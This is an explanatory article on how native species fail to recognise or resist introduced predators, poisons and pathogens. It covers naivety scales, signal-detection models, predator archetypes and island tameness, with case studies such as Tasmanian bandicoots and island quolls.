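# Naive native species and novel weapons in biological invasions

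## What does it mean for a native species to be naive?

In the study of biological invasions, a native species is naive if it fails to recognise an unfamiliar enemy, or to respond to it effectively, because neither the living animals nor their ancestors have encountered it. Ecologists have used this idea since at least 1986, when Jared Diamond and Ted Case wrote about it, to explain why a predator that people introduce to an island or a new continent can wipe out animals there, even though its prey at home survive it. Native species can have much the same problem with unfamiliar poisonous prey, plant chemicals and diseases.

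One example comes from Hobart, Tasmania, where bandicoots, small marsupials that dig for their food, visit back yards from nearby bushland. Frank, Carthey and Banks (2016), in *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?*, asked 548 residents about the bandicoots they saw, the droppings they found and the pets they kept. Bandicoots were as likely to visit yards with dogs as yards without, even though more than 25 residents reported that a pet had killed one. In an earlier survey in Sydney, on the Australian mainland, Carthey and Banks (2012), in *When Does an Alien Become a Native Species?*, found that bandicoots dug fewer holes in yards where a dog lived, but not in yards where a cat lived. Most of the dogs spent the night indoors, so they were unlikely to have chased the bandicoots away.

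The proposed explanation is that domestic dogs are closely related to dingoes, which have lived on the mainland for about 4,000 years but never reached Tasmania. Domestic dogs came to Tasmania only about 200 years ago, and cats arrived about as recently in both the mainland and Tasmania.

However, this comparison illustrates the idea better than it proves it. In Sydney, the effect of dogs appeared in the holes bandicoots dug, but not in sightings of the animals. The Hobart survey used sightings and droppings and excluded holes, because residents might have confused them with those of echidnas and other animals. The two cities look alike on sightings, the only measure both surveys used. The bandicoots were also mostly of different species, and nobody observed an encounter between a bandicoot and a dog.

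### Native, introduced, invasive

A native species is one that reached a place without human help. An introduced species is one that people brought there, on purpose or by accident. Many ecologists call these species "alien" or "exotic". An invasive species is an introduced species that spreads and does harm. The grey squirrel is native to North America and was introduced to Britain and Ireland, where people released it repeatedly around the start of the twentieth century. It is also invasive there because it has replaced the native red squirrel across much of the red squirrel's range.

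The dingo is harder to classify. People brought it to Australia, so it is introduced by origin, but Australian federal law counts anything that arrived before 1400 as native. Carthey and Banks would replace such cut-off dates with a behavioural test: an introduced species becomes native once its native enemies recognise it and respond effectively. This has some biological appeal, but origin is the safer definition because the behavioural test would make research on naivety circular. A species would count as introduced only for as long as the natives were naive toward it.

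*Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* distinguishes two kinds of inexperienced prey, those that have never been exposed to a particular predator and those that share no evolutionary history with it. According to *Olfactory cues and the value of information*, even the first generation of animals born in a laboratory often reacts weakly to predators that their wild relatives face daily. But the same paper reports that Australian bush rats show signs of stress at the urine and fur of red foxes, with which they share no evolutionary history. Inexperience therefore makes naivety likely but does not guarantee it, and there are several competing theories about when inexperienced prey respond correctly.

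A novel weapon is a trait of an introduced species, usually a chemical, that harms natives because they have never been exposed to it. A toad's poison can be a novel weapon, as can a substance that a plant releases from its roots. The terms "novel weapon" and "naive" often apply to the same encounter, but "naive" describes the native species rather than the introduced one.

### Failing to recognise and failing to resist

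An animal is called naive if it does not recognise an enemy as dangerous, or if it has no defence that works, whether or not it recognises the enemy. These two failures call for different remedies.

Grey squirrels in Ireland fail to recognise a predator, the pine marten, and would probably struggle to escape it even if they did. Here the naive species is introduced and the predator is native. *Restoring vertebrate predator populations can provide landscape‐scale biological control* (Twining, Lawton and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with marten scent on feeders at 20 sites. Red squirrels, which evolved alongside martens, cut their visits by up to 92% for 48 hours, and those that did come spent four times as much of their time on watch. Grey squirrels did not recognise the threat and visited 36% more often on average, though the figure varied a good deal between sites. Learning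 what the scent meant would not be enough to protect them, because martens would still climb into the nests where females and young shelter in spring and summer. A grey squirrel is also roughly twice the weight of a red one, and is probably too big for many of the small cavities and thin branch ends where a red squirrel can escape.

New Zealand's kakapo, a large parrot, is vulnerable mainly because of its body and breeding habits. It evolved without mammalian predators, cannot fly, nests on the ground and gives mating calls that are easy to locate. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, put its population at 126. Even a kakapo that recognised a stoat as a predator would be unable to fly away. Animals can learn to recognise a new predator within their lifetime, sometimes quickly, but a missing physical defence usually has to evolve.

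### The levels of naivety

Early accounts treated naivety as a yes-or-no matter. In 2007 the ecologists Banks and Dickman proposed a scale instead, with three levels.

At the first level, the prey does not recognise the predator and does nothing. Papacostas and Freestone (2019), in *Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success*, found this in the hard clam of the American east coast, which digs deeper when it detects a predator. They kept clams for a week beside a caged crab of one of three species, or with no crab. The clams dug deepest beside the native blue crab. They dug no deeper beside the Asian shore crab, which had reached the area only 25 to 30 years before, than they did with no crab. Their depth beside the European green crab, present since 1817, was in between, but did not differ reliably from their depth beside either of the other crabs. The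 clams came from hatcheries, so their different responses to the native crab and the newcomer were probably inherited rather than learned.

At the second level, the prey recognises the danger but responds in the wrong way. The standard example is an animal that freezes before a predator that hunts by scent, which can still smell it. The Asian shore crab, this time as prey, has been tested for this kind of mistake. When Papacostas and Freestone let it smell an adult blue crab, it fed less, so it had evidently noticed something, but it kept moving about, while green crabs and young blue crabs stayed still for most of the trial. The researchers then tethered crabs of each species in the open for 24 hours. Predators ate every Asian shore crab, one green crab and one young blue crab. The test used 11 animals, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size. Native mammals may make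 the same sort of mistake. *Australian native mammals recognise and respond to alien predators* (Banks, Carthey and Bytheway, 2018) brought together seven Australian studies of cats, and in four of them the prey reacted to signs of cats by taking risks.

Prey at the third level respond appropriately, but the predator still defeats them. Twining and colleagues describe how the small native island foxes soon changed when they were active after golden eagles colonised islands off California, but their numbers still fell. The eagles flew there on their own, which shows that naivety requires an unfamiliar enemy but not necessarily an introduced one.

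Many accounts add a fourth level, excessive response, in which the prey hides for so long or is so vigilant that it loses feeding time it could safely have used. This level was not part of Banks and Dickman's 2007 scale, though sources disagree about its origin. Carthey and Blumstein credit the first three levels to Banks and Dickman and the fourth to a review that Carthey and Banks published in 2014. Banks, who co-wrote both works, listed only three levels when he described the 2007 scale again with Frank and colleagues. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* (Wooster, Ramp and colleagues, 2024) attributes all four to 2007. The error may come from a diagram in Carthey and Blumstein's paper that shows the four levels together under Banks and Dickman's name.

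Excessive response is also the hardest level to demonstrate, because it requires showing that caution did the animals more harm than good. Wooster and colleagues put fox droppings beside trays of peanuts in deserts on three continents. Small mammals in Australia, where foxes are introduced, cut their time at the trays more than those in Israel and North America did. But the amount they ate did not change, so their shorter visits did not establish that they were overreacting.

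Banks and Dickman expected prey that survive the predator's initial impact to move up the scale as the predator becomes familiar. Carthey and Blumstein attach a forecast to each level, from very poor for prey that do not recognise the threat to good for prey that only overreact, but they call these categories subjective and in need of testing. The third level, where prey have a suitable response but are physically unable to carry it out, gives some reason to doubt the ranking. Corsican mouflon, wild sheep that people had brought to the French Alps, could not follow the native chamois onto high ground in deep snow, and they declined to local extinction after wolves returned. Prey at this level may be no better off than prey that never notice the predator.

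### Poison, plant chemicals and disease

Banks and Dickman wrote about prey, but Carthey and Banks argue that naivety also arises between competitors, between hosts and parasites, and between plants and the animals that eat them. The table extends the scale to three other encounters.

| Level | Predator meets poisonous prey | Plant meets a new chemical | Host meets a new pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
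| No recognition | Eats it as ordinary food | Does not react | Immune system does not detect the infection |
| Inappropriate response | Bites first and lets go too late | No clear counterpart | Immune system mounts a defence suited to some other pathogen |
| Appropriate response, overcome | Hardly arises: refusing the food is enough | Breaks down some of the chemical, but too little | Right defence, too weak or too slow |
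| Excessive response | Refuses harmless prey that looks similar | Spends on defence what it needs for growth | Immune reaction injures the host itself |

When the invader is poisonous prey, attacking it harms the native predator. Cane toads introduced to Australia reduced some populations of freshwater crocodiles by up to 77%, according to Twining and colleagues. The rakali, a native water rat, began eating only certain non-toxic organs of the toads. This solution does not fit the scale well, because the rakali neither flees the toads nor refuses to eat them. The scale also does not account for a predator that never learns to tell a toad from a frog but can withstand the poison, since that predator would rank at the first level even though it is safe from the toads.

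The concept of naivety fits plants least well. In allelopathy, one plant harms others by releasing chemicals, and the affected plants cannot move away. Plants sense and react to substances around them, but the outcome depends mostly on whether their tissues can keep the chemical out or break it down. The naivety that matters here is therefore almost always a failure to resist, so a scale that begins with recognition adds little.

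The scale fits disease surprisingly well, because immune systems must recognise what they attack. But this recognition happens between molecules, so an "inappropriate" response cannot mean that the animal chose badly. Biologists divide the host's response into resistance, which limits the amount of infection, and tolerance, which limits the damage that a given infection does. A tolerant host can stay healthy while heavily infected, an outcome with no equivalent for a clam that a crab has eaten.

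The species in these encounters lack a shared history. Saul and Jeschke (2015) base their account on such history in *Eco-evolutionary experience in novel species interactions*, and apply it to invasive species, emerging pathogens, genetically modified organisms and resurrected species. Their concept covers more kinds of encounter than the levels of naiveté do, but it doesn't specify what goes wrong in each case.

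### Measuring naivety and ruling out other causes

Studies of naivety measure different things, such as holes in lawns or minutes at a feeding tray. To compare or pool their results, researchers use effect sizes, which are standard measures of how large a difference is. For the Hobart bandicoots, the effect size was an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a sighting in yards with and without dogs, so 1 means no difference. The estimate was 1.05, but the uncertainty range, from 0.68 to 1.62, is wide enough that the bandicoots may still modestly avoid dogs.

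A meta-analysis statistically combines the effect sizes of many studies, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. It can reveal an average effect that single studies are too small to detect. However, it is limited to what those studies measured, so a pooled result on how prey react to a predator's scent does not show whether they then escape.

Harm by an introduced species does not by itself prove naivety. *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* gives two main reasons why native prey collapse: poor responses to the predator, and high predator density, which makes encounters frequent. Introduced predators often reach high numbers because they have left behind the larger predators, competitors and parasites that limited them in their native range, or because they have other prey to eat. The eagles that ate island foxes, for example, could also live on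 introduced pigs. Enough predators can wipe out a local prey population even if the prey recognise them well. Habitat loss and climate change can cause the same decline, and Carthey and Blumstein accept that these may sometimes outweigh predation.

To show that prey die because they are naive, a researcher has to change the prey's behaviour and hold the predator constant. Papacostas and Freestone did this by letting some clams dig to the shallow depth they choose when they ignore the Asian shore crab, and placing others by hand 2.3 centimetres down, where clams go when they detect a blue crab. They then put one shore crab in each tank for a day. The crabs ate twice as many shallow clams as deep ones.

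## What decides whether prey recognise a predator they have never met?

Biologists have four main explanations for why some prey recognise a new predator and others do not. Prey may inherit a template, a sensitivity to the smell, shape or sound of particular predators. They may be wary of anything unfamiliar. They may recognise the newcomer because it resembles a predator they already know, or they may learn about it during their own lives. An animal can use more than one of these mechanisms, but each leads to a different prediction.

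An inherited template should work only against the predators that shaped it and others with nearly the same cues. General wariness should protect prey from any newcomer, but it should also make them flee often from harmless animals. If recognition depends on resemblance, prey should respond more weakly the less the new predator is like the old ones. If learning matters most, inexperienced animals should do badly even against predators that their species has faced for thousands of years. The farmed crayfish in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship* did. They ignored the smell of largemouth bass, with which their species shares an evolutionary history, while wild-caught crayfish reacted strongly. Among crayfish tethered outdoors, predators took the farmed ones at three times the rate of the wild-caught ones.

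Guiden, Bartel and colleagues (2019), in *Predator–Prey Interactions in the Anthropocene*, divide predation into overlap, avoidance and escape. The four explanations are mostly about avoidance. Prey have no need to recognise a predator if the two are never active in the same place at the same time.

### Fleeing as a decision under uncertainty

A smell or a moving shadow rarely proves that a predator is near. An animal that flees from every cue loses feeding time, and one that waits for certainty is likely to die. Signal detection theory, the mathematics of acting on unreliable signals, can be used to calculate the best compromise between these two risks.

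Let q be the probability that a cue means danger and c the cost of a needless flight. Let m be the cost of ignoring a real predator, that is, how much worse off the animal is than if it had fled. Fleeing then wastes (1 − q)c on average, and staying costs qm. Fleeing is better when qm is greater than (1 − q)c, which rearranges to:

q > c/(c + m)

In an example with invented numbers, a needless flight does a small marsupial 1 unit of harm and ignoring a predator does 49. The threshold for fleeing is then a 1/50, or 2%, chance that the threat is real, so the animal should flee even if the great majority of its alarms are false.

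Suppose a native predator is nearby on 10 evenings out of 1,000. The marsupial smells it on 6 of those evenings, and also on 10 safe evenings, because old scent lingers. When the marsupial smells the predator, then, it is nearby 6 times out of 16, or 37.5% of the time. The marsupial flees because this is far above 2%.

Now a fox replaces the native predator. It is nearby just as often and its scent is just as reliable a sign of danger, so the true probability of danger is still 37.5%. But the marsupial's ancestors never met a fox. Smells of this kind came from harmless animals and were no more common on dangerous evenings than on safe ones. The marsupial therefore reacts as if the danger were the usual 1% and keeps feeding. It loses 18.4 units on average by staying, when it would have lost 0.6 by fleeing.

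Selection and learning, not calculation, fit an animal's reactions to past conditions. Prey fail to recognise a predator, and die, when a cue no longer means what it did under those conditions.

Ehlman, Trimmer and Sih (2019), in *Prey Responses to Exotic Predators*, built a model of this kind for introduced predators. As expected, prey responded poorly to predators that did not closely resemble familiar ones. More surprisingly, prey that had evolved where danger was easy to tell from safety could be more vulnerable to a new predator. This is probably because such prey can safely ignore anything but a clear sign of danger in their original environment, and a new predator may not give one. A history with many or varied native predators sometimes helped the prey and sometimes made them more vulnerable.

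The values of c and m also depend on the animal's state, since a starving animal can hardly go without feeding. Trimmer, Ehlman and colleagues (2017), in *The erroneous signals of detection theory*, found that this can mean prey should flee less readily where predators are more common, the opposite of what seems obvious. Their simulated animal used one unit of energy in each period, gained two by foraging, and needed a reserve of ten to breed. The more common predators were, the stronger the signal of danger had to be before fleeing was worthwhile, because fleeing ran down the animal's reserves and it then had to feed later, when the danger was just as great. If the danger was likely to pass soon, it again made sense to flee and feed later.

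Holen and Sherratt (2021), in *Coping with Danger and Deception*, answered this criticism of the standard theory by reviewing lesser-known models that allow for repeated encounters. The threshold c/(c + m) still holds for each decision, but treating c and m as fixed is a mistake when comparing a safe place with a dangerous one.

### The price of general wariness

Prey could avoid fatally overlooking a new predator by reacting to a wider range of cues. *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes general cues, such as the chemicals an injured fish releases whatever predator wounded it, from specific cues, such as the urine of one kind of predator. Prey that can easily escape at the last moment risk little by waiting for a specific cue, but missing a warning is more dangerous for prey that struggle to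 escape. By this reasoning, animals that coped easily with their old predators may be more likely to overlook a new one.

Reacting to every newcomer also has dangers. Trimmer, Ehlman and Sih (2017), in *Predicting behavioural responses to novel organisms*, modelled prey that mistake harmless newcomers, such as tourists, for predators. More of the prey died, even though the newcomers killed none of them, because the prey fled so often that their energy reserves fell and they then had to feed even when real predators might be about.

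General wariness is worthwhile only under some conditions. *When Is General Wariness Favored in Avoiding Multiple Predator Types?* (Brilot, Bateson and colleagues, 2012) models a songbird that can escape a cat by flying into a tall tree or a hawk by flying into dense cover. A higher risk of cats should make the bird quicker to take cover from hawks mainly when cover also gives some protection against cats. Difficulty in telling the two predators apart did not favour wariness, as the researchers had expected it would, because the bird did best by acting on whichever predator was more likely. A harmless animal that resembled a predator could make the bird slower to react to the real one.

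The songbird model deals with predators the bird already knows, so it applies only indirectly to new ones. But it suggests that prey with an all-purpose defence, such as hiding, benefit more from general wariness than prey with a different defence for each enemy.

### Predator archetypes

Cox and Lima (2006) give the best-known account of resemblance in *Naiveté and an aquatic–terrestrial dichotomy in the effects of introduced predators*. They place two predators in the same archetype if the same defences work against both, and they predict that prey will be naive only toward archetypes that are new to them.

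This definition is circular if taken literally, because one would have to know that a defence works against a predator before assigning that predator to an archetype. Cox and Lima therefore suggested using taxonomic family as a stand-in for archetype. This makes the idea testable, though related predators do not always hunt in the same way.

They also used the idea to explain a geographical pattern. Land animals have repeatedly spread between continents, so continental prey have met many kinds of predator and should seldom be naive. Lakes and rivers are more isolated, so their animals should be naive more often. Cox (2007), in *Prey Naiveté*, found support for this in the published literature, but complained that naivety had become a truism that few people studied.

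Experiments since then give the archetype idea partial support. In the 1960s people brought peacock bass to Panama's Chagres river system for sport fishing. These fish belong to a different family from the main native predator and chase prey by day, while the native predator ambushes prey at night. Sharpe, de Lira and colleagues (2020), in *Testing the prey naiveté hypothesis*, added water from peacock bass tanks to aquariums that each held three small native fish. Fish from a stream without peacock bass did not react, but fish from a river that the bass had invaded in 1967 did. There was only one site of each kind, so another difference between the sites could explain the result. Also, only one of the two populations reacted to the native predator.

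Freshwater prey are not always naive. *Antipredator Responses by Native Mosquitofish to Non-Native Cichlids* found that mosquitofish with no experience of the introduced African jewelfish responded to it as well as experienced mosquitofish did. The jewelfish may have been similar enough to a native predator, or the mosquitofish may rely on general cues, but the experiment could not distinguish between these explanations.

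Living alongside one predator does not always help prey recognise another. *Knocking on Heaven's Door* found that island skinks avoided the smell of feral cats, which they had lived beside for centuries, but not the smell of the small Indian mongoose, which they had never met. Geckos on the island avoided neither smell.

Smell may explain some of these limits. Carthey, Bucknall and colleagues (2017), in *Novel predators emit novel cues*, analysed about 200 samples of urine, droppings and bedding from Australian predators. Some were marsupials (quolls and Tasmanian devils) and others were placental mammals, the group that includes dogs, cats and foxes. The two groups gave off different mixtures of chemicals, most clearly in urine. Dingoes and domestic dogs were the only pair that matched in all three kinds of sample, which fits the finding that Sydney's bandicoots are cautious around dogs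 but not cats. The bedding results fit less well, because cat and dingo bedding did not differ reliably in smell.

Some biologists have proposed that all meat-eaters share a smell that prey could recognise without experience. Rats and mice avoid one candidate, a compound common in the urine of placental carnivores. But no single compound has frightened every kind of prey tested, and in the Australian samples the differences came from dozens of compounds. The chemical analysis shows differences that prey could detect, but not which ones they use.

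### Black rats and garden skinks in Sydney

Black rats reached Australia with European settlers in or after 1788. Native rats of the same genus have lived there for over a million years. One of them, the bush rat, looks much like the black rat and sometimes eats small vertebrates. If archetypes matter, Australian lizards should be fairly well prepared for black rats.

Smith, Dickman and Banks (2017), in *Using effect size benchmarks to assess when alien impacts are actually alien*, tested this on the garden skink, a small lizard common around Sydney. They trapped and removed black rats at four of eight one-hectare woodland sites and left the rats alone at the other four. Trapping kept the density at 1.7 rats per hectare, compared with 18 at the untrapped sites. After 18 months, they caught about half as many skinks per day where rats were common.

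The two groups differed by 0.92 standard deviations. A meta-analysis by Salo and colleagues had found that effect sizes typically ranged from 0.40 to 0.91 for native predators and from 1.22 to 3.05 for introduced ones. The black rats' effect was just above the native range and well below the introduced one, so Smith and colleagues concluded that the skinks were coping with black rats roughly as they would with a native predator.

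The result fits the archetype idea but is weak evidence for it. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). With only four sites in each group, the usual formula gives the effect size a 95% range of roughly −0.5 to 2.4, which overlaps both benchmarks. No one tested whether the skinks recognised a black rat. The effect may have been moderate simply because black rats seldom eat skinks; skink remains turn up in only about 2% of the rats' droppings.

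A second experiment, by Smith and colleagues, came closer to measuring behaviour. They fitted some tree trunks with metal collars that stopped rats from climbing, and others with collars that had gaps to let rats past. Observers saw 57% to 68% fewer skinks on the trees that rats could climb. Since the counts took place around midday and rats are active at night, the skinks may have been avoiding places that rats use, although predation could also have reduced their numbers.

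In New Zealand, by comparison, reptiles evolved without mammalian predators, and one skink of similar size increased thirtyfold after rat control. The archetype idea predicts this, but the two cases differed in species, habitat and method. Whether a new predator resembles a familiar one may also depend on the prey. Black rats climb well, and Smith and colleagues point out that they are a new kind of threat to Australian birds that nest in trees, even if they are a familiar one to lizards that spend time on the ground.

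### Eight hypotheses and eleven scenarios

Carthey and Blumstein tried to combine the competing explanations into one scheme. They use the history that prey share with a predator to pick one of eight hypotheses, then predict whether the prey will recognise the predator and how the prey population will fare.

| Prey's history with the predator | Hypothesis | Recognition? | Forecast for prey |
|---|---|---|---|
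| 1. Native predator, still present | Adaptation | Yes | Good or very good |
| 2. Native predator returns; other predators remained | Multipredator: defences against different predators are inherited together | Yes | Good or very good |
| 3. Native predator returns after a short absence; no others remained | Adaptation | Yes | Good or very good |
| 4. The same, after a medium absence | Recoverable template: some experience reactivates an inborn response | Yes | Good or very good |
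| 5. The same, after a long absence | Relaxed selection: prey lose defences they no longer need | No | Very poor |
| 6. New predator, similar to a familiar one | Archetype | Yes | Good or very good |
| 7. New predator of an unfamiliar type, with general signs of danger | Labelling: prey react to signs such as a meat-eater's smell, or to novelty itself | Yes | Very good to poor |
| 8. New predator, neither similar nor showing such signs | Naivety | No | Very poor |
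| 9. New predator; prey evolved without any | Naivety | No | Very poor |
| 10. Introduced predator, too recent for prey to have adjusted | Naivety | No | Very poor |
| 11. Introduced predator, present long enough for prey to adjust | Rapid change, by learning or evolution | Yes | Very good to poor |

Under this scheme, two prey species can both recognise a predator and still have different prospects. Prey that recognise an archetype already have a defence that works, and their main risk is overreacting, whereas prey that merely sense danger may use a defence meant for another enemy.

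It is less useful for prediction. Carthey and Blumstein admit that nobody can say what a "medium" absence is for a given species. Scenarios 10 and 11 have a similar problem, because often the only way to know whether prey have had long enough to adjust is to see whether they have adjusted.

### When the predator is naive too

Sih and colleagues distinguish the harm predators do by killing from the harm they do through fear, such as lost feeding time. If a new predator resembles a native one, inexperienced prey may respond well, with only slightly more of them killed than before. If they fail to recognise it, they lose little feeding time but many of them die. Prey that recognise the predator but respond wrongly suffer both kinds of harm. European water voles, for example, have an inborn fear of the introduced American mink and hide from it in their burrows, but female mink are small enough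 to follow them in.

Naivety makes each encounter with an introduced predator more deadly, and it can also help the predator become numerous. The predator gets energy to breed from the prey it kills, but none from prey it frightens away.

But an introduced predator has no experience of its new prey either, or of the larger predators that might eat it. In Papacostas and Freestone's study, clams did not recognise the Asian shore crab that hunted them, but the crab also responded poorly to the native blue crab. Sih and colleagues suggest that many introduced predators fail to establish themselves because of their inexperience. They expect a newcomer to do best where its prey and enemies resemble those it left behind, so it knows how to deal with them, but no native predator resembles the newcomer, so the native species do not know how to deal with it.

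Inexperience may also harm predators less than prey. In *Deadly intentions*, Bytheway, Price and Banks (2016) presented wild foxes with the smell of long-nosed bandicoots at an Australian site where the foxes had never met a bandicoot. The foxes showed more interest in it than in the smell of black rats, which share an evolutionary history with foxes. A fox loses very little by investigating a strange smell and finding no food, but a bandicoot would lose a lot of feeding time if it fled from every strange smell.

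## Why do animals on islands lose their fear, and how fast?

Charles Darwin visited the Galápagos Islands in 1835 and found the birds so tame that he could push a hawk off a branch with the muzzle of his gun. He came to believe that animals on remote islands flee less readily because predators are rare or absent there. Biologists now call this reduced fear island tameness. Darwin also saw that a predator brought in by people can do great harm before the native animals' instincts adjust. This later happened on Guam, where an introduced snake nearly wiped out the forest birds.

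Island tameness differs somewhat from naivety toward a new predator. A tame island animal may have lost a wariness that its ancestors had. A naive bandicoot, by contrast, may ignore a fox because its ancestors never met one, yet still be wary of owls.

### Measuring tameness

Researchers usually measure tameness by flight initiation distance, which is how close a threat comes before the animal flees. A researcher normally acts as the threat, walking toward the animal at a steady speed and recording the distance when it flees.

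Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, collected measurements of how close a person could come before a lizard fled, for 66 species, 25 of them from islands. The farther an island was from the mainland, the closer its lizards let people come. The contrast is especially large in chuckwallas, big plant-eating lizards of the North American deserts. The mainland species fled when a person was 18.9 metres away, a species 11 kilometres offshore at 4.5 metres, and one 37 kilometres offshore at 1.4 metres. The island species let people come closer even though they are larger, and larger lizards generally fled sooner.

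Most differences were much smaller. In the published data, the median distance is about 1.7 metres for island species and 2.5 metres for mainland species, before adjusting for body size or walking speed.

Ancestry could have distorted the result. Ten island species descended from one tame ancestor are one case of tameness, not ten, and tame lineages might be better at settling on islands. Cooper and his co-authors ran their analysis with and without a family tree of the lizards. Including the tree made the fit to the data worse, which suggests that ancestry explained little of the variation in flight distance once body size, walking speed and isolation were accounted for. But 13 of the 25 island species are Caribbean anoles, and the data include no mainland anole to compare them with.

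The analysis also did not measure predation. Remote islands tend to have fewer predators, but they may also have less food, which would give lizards more reason to keep feeding instead of running. Other lizard studies that Cooper and colleagues cite provide more direct evidence that predators matter. On the islets around Ibiza, for example, wall lizards flee sooner where predation is heavier.

### Why fear disappears

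Relaxed selection occurs when the danger that a trait protects against disappears. On an island without predators, fleeing wastes feeding time, so animals that flee less can eat more and leave more young. Over generations, the population becomes tamer.

Island animals should lose a defence such as fear quickly only if keeping it greatly hinders survival or reproduction. When predators disappear, for example, male guppies soon lose their camouflage because females prefer bright males (Blumstein 2009). A defence that does little harm can last much longer. According to *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* (2023), California ground squirrels can still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years apart from them.

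Selection also needs inherited differences between individuals. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (2022) describes Père David's deer, which still groom themselves as if to remove ticks, although they have lived in captivity with few or no ticks for about 800 years. All of them descend from 18 animals, so there may have been too little genetic variation for the habit to disappear.

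Tameness can also appear without any evolution. If animals need experience of predators to become wary, a single generation without predators will be tame, but its descendants could become wary again if they encounter predators. One species may have both inherited and learned fears. Frank and colleagues mention that captive tammar wallabies, from populations that had lived apart from mammalian predators for 9,500 years, tried to escape from a stuffed fox but ignored the smell of a fox. The wallabies may inherit a fear of how predators look but have to learn to fear their smell.

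### When one predator remains

Many islands have lost some predators and kept others. Blumstein's multipredator hypothesis is that defences against different predators are linked, so they evolve as a package. If so, one remaining predator is enough to preserve them all, but prey that lose their last predator should become tame quickly. If each defence evolved separately, prey would lose only those that worked against the missing predators.

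Kangaroos and wallabies give this some support. Tammar wallabies in New Zealand, where they have no predators, completely lost their antipredator behaviour, whereas species that lost only one or two predators changed little. Tasmania lost the thylacine, a large marsupial carnivore, in the twentieth century, but still has smaller marsupial carnivores. Blumstein and Daniel (2003) found that Tasmanian pademelons, small wallabies vulnerable to these carnivores, still adjusted their behaviour to group size, apparently because there is safety in numbers. Results for larger kangaroos and wallabies were harder to interpret, since thylacines may never have hunted them much.

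*What Need for Speed?* (2025) reports that island lizards sprint slowest where they have no predators and at middling speeds where they have any kind of predator. One remaining predator seems to preserve at least part of their ability to escape.

Other evidence from kangaroos and wallabies counts against the hypothesis. *How to behave when marooned* (2022) reports that, across 14 species, island animals are less watchful than mainland ones and spend more time feeding. But in 2005, Blumstein and Daniel found no difference in flight distance between islands and the mainland. If watchfulness can decline while flight distance stays the same, the two are not very tightly linked. Blumstein and Daniel also suggested that something about island life other than predation might cause tameness.

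### Thirteen generations without dingoes

The northern quoll is a spotted, carnivorous marsupial about the size of a kitten. In 2003, conservationists moved 64 quolls from the Australian mainland to two islands off Arnhem Land, because poisonous cane toads were spreading across the quolls' range. The islands had neither toads nor the quolls' main predators. Within five years the island population had grown to 5,600, according to Australian Geographic's *Relocated quolls thrive offshore*.

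Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested whether quolls from one of the islands still recognised dingoes and cats after 13 generations. The quolls could reach food only by putting their snouts through a hole in a box, and the researchers lined some of the holes with dingo or cat fur. Quolls caught on the mainland avoided the smell of both predators, but island quolls did not.

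The researchers also tested the captive-born young of both groups. The young of mainland quolls avoided the smells, so their parents' wariness was probably inherited rather than learned from encounters with predators, although mothers may have influenced their young while rearing them.

If the difference is genetic, selection must have been strong. Suppose, to take invented figures, that wary and fearless quolls each breed true, and that the wary share fell from 95% to 5% in 13 generations. The ratio of wary to fearless quolls then fell from 19:1 to 1:19, or by a factor of 361. If being wary reduces the number of surviving young by a fraction s, then:

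(1 − s)^13 = 1/361, so s ≈ 0.36

Wary quolls would have had to leave 36% fewer surviving young in every generation, and missed meals alone seem unlikely to explain such a large difference. Research on farm animals links fearful temperaments to lower fertility, so fear may have declined partly because bolder quolls bred faster.

In 2016, researchers released 29 island quolls in Kakadu National Park on the mainland. Jolly, Kelly and colleagues (2018), in *Out of the frying pan*, report that 22 had learned to avoid toads and all 29 had received very basic anti-predator training. After three weeks of tracking, three of the toad-trained quolls were still alive at the site. Kakadu National Park's *Expansion of the ‘Toad Smart’ Quolls Project* attributes six deaths to dingoes and four to toads. Of nine more quolls released in 2017, two survived, five were probably killed by toads and one by a dingo.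 The park then stopped the releases until researchers could improve the method.

The quoll deaths from dingo attacks in 2016 are consistent with the quolls' loss of wariness but do not prove that it was the cause. Dingoes had killed many quolls in Kakadu before, and they may hunt more effectively where fire has damaged the landscape. The releases also included no mainland quolls, so there is no way to tell whether warier animals would have survived better.

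### Bandicoots, dogs and dingoes

The island quolls stopped recognising a predator their ancestors recognised. Tasmania's bandicoots, which visit yards with dogs as readily as yards without, may never have recognised dogs. They evolved alongside Tasmanian devils, quolls and owls, so Frank and colleagues did not expect them to be tame in general. Under the multipredator hypothesis, these predators should have preserved the bandicoots' existing defences, but those defences would not necessarily help them recognise a dog.

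Mainland bandicoots that failed to avoid dingoes would have been more likely to die, so the survivors' descendants may have inherited a wariness that also works against dogs. It is less likely that native marsupial predators had already prepared mainland bandicoots for dogs, because Tasmanian bandicoots evolved with similar predators and do not seem to avoid dogs.

Hobart's bandicoots might also recognise dogs but visit the yards anyway for food and shelter. Frank and colleagues doubted this because they saw no reason it would be true in Hobart but not in Sydney. However, they did not measure how hungry the bandicoots were in either city.

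They concluded that 200 years with dogs is too short for bandicoots to learn or evolve to avoid them, but that 4,000 years is long enough. The gap between those figures is very wide, and the upper one is uncertain. Jolly, Webb and colleagues (2020), in *Training fails to elicit behavioral change in a marsupial suffering evolutionary loss*, put the time quolls have lived with dingoes at about 8,000 years. The number of years may also matter less than the number of deaths. Only 14 of the 548 Hobart residents reported that a dog had killed a bandicoot, so pet dogs may exert little selection.

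It can be hard to tell whether a species lost an ability or never had it. Lizards native to the Balearic Islands do not react to the smell of snakes, and *From tameness to wariness* leaves both explanations open. The lizards died out on the main island of Menorca after people introduced new predators.

### Island natives that are still wary

Some island animals do recognise introduced species. In *Knocking on Heaven's Door*, researchers in New Caledonia let skinks and geckos choose between hiding under a scented tile and an unscented one. The skinks avoided the scents of cats and cane toads, although cane toads had never become established there. But the researchers had added poison from the toads' glands to the toad scent, so the skinks may have reacted to a noxious chemical without recognising a toad.

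The skinks may have been somewhat wary of mongooses, although the headline result suggests they were indifferent. The published estimates imply that skinks that chose a tile picked the unscented one about 74% of the time when the other smelled of cat, and 66% of the time when it smelled of mongoose. The mongoose result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.056).

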